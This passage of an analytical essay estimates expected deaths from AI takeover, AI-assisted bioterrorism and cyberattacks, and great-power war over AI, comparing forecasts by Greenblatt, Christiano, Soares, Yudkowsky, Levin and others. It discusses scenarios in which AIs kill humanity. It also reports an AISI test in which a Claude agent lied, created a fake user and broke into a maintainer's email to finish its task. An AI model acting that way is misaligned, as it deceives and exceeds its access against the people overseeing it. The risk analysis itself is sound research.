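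Greenblatt answered that a slight motive, as the notes use the term, means a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however much that fraction could achieve. Most people wouldn't exterminate an alien species to gain one more galaxy, and an AI might have similar scruples about people who already exist. This clarification is fair, but it makes the 85% harder to believe, because the AI would have to keep wanting humans around even after learning how much else it could have.

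The final estimate depends heavily on that 85%. Another reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AI cares even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. At 15%, with the other 20% unchanged, people survive the expansion in only 0.15 × 0.80, or 12%, of takeovers. Expansion then kills most or all of humanity in nearly nine out of ten takeovers, instead of one in four.

### What Greenblatt counts as a death

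Greenblatt counts some people as dead even though their bodies would survive. His definition of death includes anyone whom an AI alters without informed consent, if the person would consider the change as bad as death or if it turns them into someone extremely different. Rewiring every brain on Earth to approve of the AI would therefore count as extinction. Uploading people without their consent also counts as killing them, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. People who choose to be uploaded count as alive.

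One reader described an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, life in a shelter and a far more comfortable existence as an upload. Many might choose to be uploaded, but it's not obvious that this would be meaningful consent, or that most people today would call the result survival. Greenblatt doesn't think the treatment of unwanted uploads changes the numbers much, since keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources.

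In these notes, extinction means that everyone is dead, in the broad sense above, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. In a slow extinction, such as the earlier example of a humanity that can no longer have children, some people alive today could die of old age well before the end. The sum still counts every extinction as the death of everyone now living, which hardly matters if most extinctions follow quickly after the takeover.

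The count also leaves out fates as bad as death or worse, and any harm to survivors who have lost control over their future.

### The case that nearly everyone dies

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect a death fraction close to 1 from superintelligent AI. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. The AI can use the energy in living things, and if it surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all the light, the Earth freezes. The vastly greater energy elsewhere doesn't save anyone, because the AI can take both.

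Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have a further reason to kill people, because those who have just built one superintelligence could build another that could be a serious rival. Killing them is easier than watching them forever. People also can't expect to be spared for being useful, because a sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter they are made of into a better trading partner. Similarly, the number of horses fell dramatically when cars arrived, and the remaining horses survive because some humans like having them around.

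Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024) accepts that an AI could spare us by giving up very little energy. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its collectors for our sunlight would lose only that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but won't send the money to a stranger who has given him no reason to. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that doesn't value our survival would likewise not give up even this small share of its energy.

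The two camps largely agree about how much an AI would give up by sparing humans, but disagree about whether it would want to spare them. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its own values, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He and Yudkowsky develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mainly argue that preferences interfere with each other. People like to preserve nature, but many would remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could. An AI that liked to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

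Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that there are many ways to care about people and that few of them are good. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might build a small world that satisfies people's cruelty along with their kindness, or govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. Or it might decide that all animals count nearly as much as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, and expect the real outcome to be stranger.

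People die in only some of these examples, though. The unguarded wishes and the worms kill people, and an AI that edits humans drastically enough kills them by Greenblatt's definition. People stay alive in the cruel little world and under the values of the 2020s. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a slightly caring AI would provide a *wonderful* future, but keeping people alive is a separate and much less demanding goal.

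Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim to be certain that everyone would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title of their book to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, which is right to do even if a doctor might conceivably save them. In the discussion under the 2023 post, Soares went further and called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But Soares expects such an AI to build an improved copy of humanity, and doesn't count that as sparing the original. Soares also wrote there that the post argued only that an indifferent AI would kill us, and that whether it would be indifferent needed a separate argument.

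### Christiano's reply and forecasts

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, replied to Soares that he thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was "more like a 50% than a 99%".

In reply, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources from human extinction. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed everyone, so the argument should be about those preferences. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people happily spend far more than that on the environment, on animals they aren't especially fond of, and on respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano saw no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that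 an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made it.

Christiano considered total indifference a less likely cause of mass death than three others. He thought the most likely was war between powerful AIs. A delay of a few days would matter little to AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war, so none of them could risk being careful with the Earth. Weak AIs might also kill many people during a takeover, for instance by making threats and carrying them out. And some AIs might have preferences incompatible with our survival, such as a wish to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

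Soares answered that drawn-out fights between AIs were unlikely, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. A quick victory would remove what Christiano considers the most likely cause of death, but Soares expects the winner to be indifferent to humans and so isn't any more hopeful.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit study discussed earlier, sided with Christiano. Soares had argued that killing people was easier than monitoring them. Shulman replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with feeding the person, and that neither would take a trillionth of the AI's resources. Shulman also cared about accuracy for its own sake. Most people care much more about whether they and their families die than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain, if it isn't, would mislead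 them about what they care about most. Shulman wrote that climate activists, likewise, shouldn't falsely claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everybody.

In 2023 Christiano also published separate probabilities for takeover and for mass death, with a warning to treat them as having half a significant figure:

- An AI takeover: 22%.
- Most humans die because of a takeover, within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete: 11%.
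- Most humans die in the same period for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism: 9%.

Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that most people die if there is a takeover. This figure is approximate because the 22% has no time limit, though Christiano put almost all of the takeover risk inside the same ten years. Christiano added that the probability of most people dying was fairly close to the expected fraction of people who die. If the two are treated as equal, takeovers would kill about 880 million of 8 billion people in expectation, and the other causes about 720 million. An estimate of deaths from advanced AI that considered only takeovers would leave out almost half of Christiano's total.

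Christiano has since come to think a takeover is much more likely. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", a risk Christiano put at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk for the next year alone nearer to 10% than to 1%.

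Christiano was much vaguer about deaths. In the lecture, he called it "reasonably likely many people would die", either during the takeover or soon afterwards if people couldn't keep their environment habitable. Wells's subheading, "AI will probably kill most of us", goes further. Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which became the headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. But the most likely cause of death can still have a probability below 50%. Combining an even chance of takeover with the 50% from 2023, which Christiano did not do in the quoted remarks, gives each person a risk of about 25%. That could easily exceed the risk of dying of heart disease or of cancer, but on average most people would survive the next three years. The expected toll would be 2 billion, more than twice the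 earlier 880 million, entirely because of the higher probability of a takeover.

### Levin's two peaks

John-Clark Levin, who admires Greenblatt's work but disagrees with the estimate, thinks that a death toll anywhere near half of humanity is unlikely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either very few deaths or almost total death:

- 29%: extinction, or a tiny fraction of humanity kept alive as if in a zoo.
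- 8%: a superintelligence kills more than 1% of people but less than 99%.
- 63%: it kills less than 1%.

Levin then reports that, given a takeover, about 89% of people die in expectation. This doesn't follow from the three probabilities alone. If the 8% group loses half of its people on average, expected deaths over all the outcomes are 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5, or 33%. To get from 33% to 89%, one has to divide by the probability of a takeover:

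$$\frac{0.29+0.04}{0.29+0.08}=\frac{0.33}{0.37}\approx 0.89$$

So the figure is right only if the 29% and the 8% are all takeovers and almost none of the 63% is. Levin doesn't state this assumption. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the death fraction would be 0.33 ÷ 0.47, or 70%. If 29 points were, it would be 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. The apparent disagreement about how deadly a takeover is could therefore be mostly about how often AIs take over while killing hardly anyone, and Levin's arguments for two peaks provide little evidence on that.

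The first of those arguments is that humans would fight back. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin therefore sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and tolerates the rest. This is a good objection to the idea that billions would die passively as a by-product of industry, but it applies mainly to an AI strong enough to exterminate humanity and still weak enough to fear it. As Christiano and Shulman argued, a much stronger AI could control the survivors with very little effort. Also, about half of the deaths that Greenblatt projects outside extinction scenarios occur during the takeover itself, when people may well be fighting back.

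Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are full, and an army protects civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Against a superintelligence, armies, hospitals, power grids and factories might all fail together. That seems right, but a collapse of defences doesn't normally kill 99% of people. Medieval Europe had no effective medicine against the Black Death, and by most estimates around half of its people or more survived. A toll of 99% would take an enemy that keeps attacking until nobody is left. So the argument is convincing for an AI that is trying to kill everyone, but much less so for one that kills people incidentally.

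Levin argues by analogy with air accidents that tolls in between would be rare. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those with at least one death, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around 35% or 50%. The range of speeds and angles at which half the passengers die is narrow, and Levin thinks the range of AI abilities and intentions that would kill half of humanity is also narrow.

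The analogy works best for disasters that hit everyone at once, such as the loss of sunlight. Passengers on a plane all go through the same crash, whereas people live in many countries with different climates, governments and food supplies. A war or a pandemic is more like a series of accidents to different aircraft, some much worse than others, so its death toll can easily fall in the middle of the range. Greenblatt has suggested elsewhere, with low confidence, that deaths in disasters of this kind might centre on about a billion. The examples included a huge war with weapons of mass destruction and a mass slaughter that slightly improves an AI's odds of keeping control. Greenblatt also noted that a war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million.

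The air-crash comparison has another problem. Most air accidents kill nobody, so if takeovers resembled them, many takeovers would kill nobody either. But Levin's argument requires the peak at low death tolls to consist almost entirely of worlds without a takeover, and nothing about air accidents supports this.

Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue superintelligence would calculate what it would lose by sparing us. Levin says that when present AIs defy people, they are usually hallucinating, acting out a malicious persona or behaving in some other deranged way, and that a deranged superintelligence might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. This weakens the argument that an AI would spare us because it would lose little, though Greenblatt's 20% already includes some allowance for irrational AIs. Levin wrote the notes in autumn 2025, and at least one later incident looks different.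 Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's account of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a software-sharing site to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it lied, created a fake user to back up its request and broke into the maintainer's email. This behaviour is alarming but not deranged, because the agent had an objective and removed an obstacle to it. One incident can't show how a superintelligence would behave, but an AI of this kind would at least respond to what it stood to lose.

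### What could change the estimates

| Estimate | Chance of extinction or near-extinction, given takeover | Death fraction, given takeover | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25% (extinction only) | About 50% | 4 billion |
| Christiano, 2023 | Not stated | About 50% | 4 billion |
| Levin | 78%, if none of the 63% are takeovers | 89%, on the same condition | 7.1 billion |
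| Soares and Yudkowsky | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Nearly 8 billion |

The estimates in the table differ by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the disagreements about how likely a takeover is. The table also doesn't show how unstable the individual estimates are. In the discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover kills more than 99% of people, then said it felt more like a third, and later revised it to 20%.

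The most useful evidence would be about motives. An experimenter could give an AI agent a task that it can finish slightly faster by harming a bystander, without mentioning the bystander in the instructions, and then measure how much speed the agent gives up to avoid the harm. Repeating the test with much larger rewards would directly address the objection about peaches and apples, by showing whether the agent gives up a fixed fraction of the reward to protect the bystander or stops doing so once the reward is large enough. Researchers could also check whether the agent's reluctance to do harm persists after further training, or when one model helps to design its successor.

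Good results would probably persuade Greenblatt and Christiano more than Soares and Yudkowsky. One reader of the debate expected at least some niceness in the first very powerful AIs because models learn from human writing. But Soares and Yudkowsky argue that kind behaviour in training is weak evidence of what an AI will do once it can reshape the world, since many different sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour while options are limited. Bad results should make both sides expect less kindness. If models dropped their scruples as soon as the rewards grew, an 85% chance of a lasting kind motive would be hard to defend.

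The number of powerful AIs and the size of the gap between them also affect how many people would die, and these are easier to observe. Several AIs of similar strength would make both the war between AIs that Christiano describes and the races that Greenblatt worries about more likely. A single AI far ahead of everyone else would have less need to kill people to take power. One reader objected to Greenblatt that takeovers without mass killing seem plausible only if one AI pulls ahead very fast, and that Greenblatt considers this kind of scenario the least likely.

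Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that an AI could also gain control gradually. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, the AIs kill most people only at the end, when it makes almost no difference to their chances of staying in power. Killing many people earlier would have provoked humans while they could still fight back. If a takeover went this way, most of the deaths would come after it and would depend on what the AIs wanted once they had nothing to fear from humans.

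## Mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI help

People could use AI to kill other people, for example by deliberately starting an epidemic or by shutting down power, water and hospitals. Unlike in a takeover, the AI systems would not be killing for their own ends. Most of humanity would almost certainly survive such an attack, so multiplying its probability by 8 billion would greatly overstate the expected deaths. The likely death toll is hard to estimate because past attacks killed very few people and the attacks that worry forecasters most have never happened.

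### What past attacks and pandemics killed

Bioterrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Five of them died in the American anthrax letter attacks of 2001. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 other crimes with biological agents from 1990 to 2015. Only one of the 42 incidents, the anthrax letters, killed anybody, and the 24 crimes killed one person in total.

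Chemical attacks have killed more people, but still not many. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 attacks, 44 deaths and 996 injuries. These figures are unreliable. The same dataset records 500 injuries from the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, whereas *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* gives 5,500. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* reports that insurgents in Iraq killed 115 people in 2006 and 2007 with chlorine attacks and truck bombings, more than twice the first paper's world total for 1970–2021. One possible reason is that the datasets treat people killed by the blast differently from people killed by the gas. These counts all exclude wars, in which states have killed far more people with chemical weapons.

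Pandemics kill on a much larger scale. The influenza of 1918–19 killed between 25 and 100 million people, and conservative estimates put its worldwide death rate at 1.66% to 2.77%, according to Chandra's *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (2013). Estimates of the toll have tended to rise, and *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* traces them from 21.5 million in the 1920s to about 50 million in 2002. Chandra raised the estimate for Japan from between 257,000 and 481,000 deaths to about 2 million. Righetti's figures for Covid-19 deaths range from 15 to 20 million.

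| Event | Deaths | Share of the world's people | The same share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism, 1970–2019 | 9 | Under 0.000001% | Under 80 |
| Chemical terrorism, 1970–2021 | 44 | Under 0.000001% | Under 80 |
| Covid-19 | 15–20 million | About 0.2% | 15–20 million |
| Influenza, 1918–19 | 25–100 million | 1.4–5.6% | 110–440 million |

As far as anyone knows, nobody released either virus as a weapon. Forecasters use pandemics as a guide because terrorists have never caused an epidemic. Righetti considers the comparison reasonable. Attackers might choose the easiest option rather than the deadliest, which would make the toll lower than in a natural pandemic. But they would also be trying to kill people, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely.

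### Why the median misleads

Death tolls of epidemics have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large events are rare, but not rare enough to ignore when calculating an average. An invented example with three sizes of attack shows the effect:

| Size of attack | Share of attacks | Deaths | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99% | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 0.9% | 100,000 | 900 |
| Large | 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |

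The median attack kills 5 people and the average attack kills about 101,000. Only one attack in a thousand is large, but large attacks account for 99% of the average. If one in two thousand were large instead, the average would fall by roughly half. Doubling the death toll of every small attack would add only 5 deaths to the average.

A record of only small attacks provides little reassurance in a world like this. If 1% of attacks are large, the chance that 66 in a row are all small is 0.99 to the power of 66, or about 51%. So the 66 incidents above, which killed a handful of people in total, are compatible with an average toll of 101,000. They are even weaker evidence than this suggests, because terrorists have never successfully used a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic, and that kind of attack would dominate the average.

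Researchers often describe the sizes of epidemics with a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that the toll exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest epidemic that counts, and a lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Suppose $x_{\min}$ is 10,000 deaths and $\alpha$ is 0.5, an invented value. The median epidemic then kills 40,000 people. The average depends on the largest toll that is possible at all. If no epidemic can kill more than 100 million people, the average is 2 million, but if an epidemic could kill all 8 billion, it is 18 million. The median is 40,000 in both cases.

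Righetti compared several estimates of the average death toll of an epidemic, based on historical data, and found that most lay between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so more than half of the average comes from epidemics larger than any in living memory. Forecasters Righetti surveyed thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the historical data imply, perhaps because such a virus is hard to create deliberately.

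### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of expert opinion on this risk, reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The respondents were 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained various abilities.

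In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

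The 0.3% forecast includes whatever help participants already expected AI to provide in 2028. It is probably still close to a forecast for a world without AI, because most participants thought the abilities in question were years away.

In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, which is 0.95 percentage points above the baseline. The estimate fell to 0.4%, or 0.1 points above the baseline, if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected the two measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

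Converting these probabilities into expected deaths requires an average death toll, which the survey doesn't provide. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the 1.2-percentage-point rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. With an average of 2.5 million deaths, which Righetti uses for epidemics above a lower threshold of 10,000, it would add 30,000. The true figure could easily be more than 25 times the minimum of 1,200.

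A later experiment made forecasters slightly less worried. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

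After seeing this, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would put the risk at 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded in a repeat of the trial, compared with 5% of the others.

In the two studies, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a real laboratory. Test scores alone are therefore a poor basis for estimating deaths. But the laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so it provides only limited reassurance about current ones.

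The later study's risk estimates are also harder to convert into deaths, because an outbreak qualified if it killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage, and accidental releases counted as well as attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of AI models' forecasts, gives 100,000 deaths or $220 billion as an example of its thresholds. An outbreak could cause either amount of damage with far fewer than 100,000 deaths.

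### From test results to expected deaths

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, converted AI capabilities into expected deaths per year. The model covers only lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have the skills, how many of those would avoid being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to kill at least 10,000 people, and how many would die if it did.

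Righetti estimates that, without new AI abilities, about 89,000 people could make a suitable virus. Very few of them would want to, so the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. An attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. The model gives a yearly epidemic risk of 0.15% and 2,000 expected deaths.

Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates with the laboratory skills by ten percentage points and can help produce attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate satisfactory. The number of capable people rises to 981,000. Righetti also assumes that some groups become up to twice as likely to try, since people are more willing to attempt something that might work. The yearly risk rises to 1.05% and the expected deaths to 14,000 a year, 12,000 of them added by AI. If AI could also help discover dangerous new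 viruses, the total would be 52,000. These figures all assume no new safeguards.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without the new abilities and 8,000 with them. They had read Righetti's draft first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates independently. Their uncertainty grew at each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a thousand for expected deaths.

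The least certain input is how many people would want to start an epidemic. Righetti compared past terrorism, attempts to assassinate US presidents and surveys of forecasters, and the resulting rates differed by orders of magnitude. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Asking for help falls far short of carrying out an attack, and five cases are too few to give a rate.

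The headline figure of 14,000 deaths a year is also lower than the expected toll, because it is the median of many simulations with different inputs, and the heavy tail raises the mean. Multiplying the 1.05% risk by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 a year. Righetti's 90% range for the same quantity runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about 58,000, and the same calculation raises the baseline from 2,000 to about 8,000. On Righetti's assumptions, AI would therefore add something like 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

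Even 50,000 extra deaths a year from epidemics is small compared with the expected toll of an AI takeover. If a takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt estimates, each percentage point of takeover risk adds 40 million expected deaths. The extra epidemic deaths would take 800 years to reach 40 million.

However, the comparison depends on how likely the largest death tolls are. Except in the scenario with new viruses, Righetti's range for the toll of one epidemic ends at 10 million deaths, fewer than Covid-19 caused. The 2008 conference's estimate of a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic with at least a billion deaths implies at least 100 million expected deaths by 2100, or more than a million a year. Some of the gap arises because the conference question also covered states and large groups. Most of it comes from tolls of a billion or more, which Righetti's model practically rules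 out.

In 2024, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 2.2% chance that biological weapons, with or without AI, would kill more than a million people in at least one year of the following decade. Averaged over the ten years, this comes to at least 2,200 expected deaths a year.

As a single figure, the death fraction for an epidemic of the kind Righetti models is about 0.03%, or 2.5 million out of 8 billion people. Assuming that everyone died would overstate the toll by a factor of 3,200. A repeat of the 1918 influenza would kill at least forty times that fraction of humanity, but the same assumption would still overstate the toll about eighteenfold, even using the highest estimate of the 1918 deaths.

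### Power, water and hospitals

Cyberattacks are common, but few deaths have been traced to them. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that from 2016 to 2021 such attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65. The connection between an attack and a death is usually indirect. King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient died during a 2024 attack on its blood-testing provider, and that a long wait for a test result contributed to the death.

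Cyberattacks rose sharply in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that AI's supporters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruption will become a way of life.

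Deaths need not rise at the same rate, because most breaches expose data without physically hurting anyone. If attacks on American hospitals rose roughly eightfold, as the rate did in the Japanese figures, and deaths rose in proportion, ransomware would kill about 56 to 90 Medicare patients a year. That is a serious harm, but tiny compared with the expected toll of an epidemic. The British agency also described the new attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, not as novel. More attacks of a familiar kind mean more small death tolls, but they provide little evidence about the rare attack that could cut off a whole country's electricity for months.

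Estimates of the harm from such an outage vary enormously. Samotsvety was unsure whether a solar storm severe enough to damage power grids would have closer to a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of killing a million people. The world depends more on electricity than it did during the 1859 storm, but grid operators coped well with a smaller storm in 2024.

Even the toll of a past outage is hard to establish. Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without power for months in 2017, and officials at first counted 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about six months, and a household survey by Harvard researchers and others gave 4,645. The official count included only deaths that doctors had linked to the storm. The later estimates also included people who died because, for example, their medical equipment stopped working.

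If the 2,975 figure is right, Hurricane Maria killed about 0.09% of Puerto Rico's 3.3 million people. The same share of the United States would be roughly 300,000 people. That number is an illustration, not a forecast. Some of Maria's victims died from the storm itself, which would make it too high. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from outside, and a whole continent without power would get much less help relative to its size. The toll also depends on whether water and hospitals fail along with the electricity, and on how soon engineers restore them. Two forecasters can agree on the probability of an attack and still disagree a hundredfold about the deaths, because one imagines a week without power and the other a year.

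Forecasters expect smaller disasters to involve infrastructure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Participants most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from accidental errors that AI introduces into critical systems.

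### Which deaths to attribute to AI

Some of the people who use AI in an attack would have carried it out anyway. Counting all of their victims would exaggerate the harm that AI does. The relevant number is the difference between two worlds:

$$D_{\text{AI}}=D_{\text{with AI}}-D_{\text{without AI}}$$

Righetti follows this rule by subtracting the baseline of 2,000 deaths from the 14,000. The rule is also why the model focuses on people without expert skills. A trained virologist or a state laboratory may already be able to cause an epidemic, so AI might add little to the danger they pose, even if they could kill many people.

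Other rules give different answers. The Institute's dashboard covers catastrophes in which AI is the "proximate cause", or immediate cause. That wording could exclude an attack that a human carried out after years of help from AI, even if the attack would have been impossible without it. Samotsvety counted an event under every heading that fitted, so a biological weapon that AI invents and a state uses in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. This is reasonable for separate forecasts, but adding the three would count the same victims three times.

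The subtraction also has to include the lives that AI saves. The World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the time needed for genetic sequencing and pathogen surveillance from weeks to hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic from 0.3% to 0.7%, and that each epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. Expected deaths rise from 7,500 to 17,500 a year. If earlier detection with AI also cuts the toll of each epidemic by 40%, expected deaths fall to 10,500, so AI adds 3,000 deaths a year instead of 10,000. If the cut is more than about 57%, AI would prevent more deaths from these attacks than it causes.

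Better detection would also help against natural pandemics, which are much more common. Samotsvety gave a 22% chance that one would kill more than a million people in at least one year of the decade, ten times their figure for biological weapons. That implies at least 22,000 expected deaths a year, so halving the toll would save at least 11,000 lives a year, nearly as many as the 12,000 deaths that AI adds in Righetti's published result. These saved lives should be subtracted from AI's toll when judging whether the world is better off with AI in biology at all, but not when deciding whether to add a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests and leaves the detection systems alone, because those people would survive with or without the safeguard.

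The choice of comparison also matters for individual companies. If several equally capable models are available, withdrawing one might prevent no deaths, because attackers could switch to another. Each developer could then truthfully claim that its own model adds nothing to the toll, even if the models together add thousands of deaths a year. The number of deaths one model adds is the right measure for a decision about that model alone, but a law that applies to every developer at once should be judged by the number that all the models add together.

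## War between great powers over AI

Governments could also go to war over AI itself. The US National Security Strategy states that AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead the field, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage. A conventional war would probably kill at most a few per cent of humanity, but a nuclear war could kill billions, mostly through famine. The expected death toll therefore depends heavily on how likely the fighting is to turn nuclear.

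### Attacking a rival's AI programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Other countries would therefore sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then have hackers covertly disrupt the model's training, then openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power plant. The next steps would be missile strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

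Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect it to restrain countries roughly as mutual assured destruction restrained the nuclear powers. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, but they advise countries to build data centres far from cities in case one happens anyway. A strike on a remote data centre might kill very few people, and almost all of the expected deaths come from the war that could follow.

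*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that large, state-backed projects might become very hard to hack. Missiles would then be the only credible threat, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires each side to see what the other is building and be able to sabotage it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing the threats with mutual restraint and assurance.

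Other critics doubt that anyone would attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China may prefer to follow closely behind American companies and copy what works. It would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to bomb them. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash judge the absolute probability of a preventive war to be low. They also think a country is more likely to attack to protect its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one.

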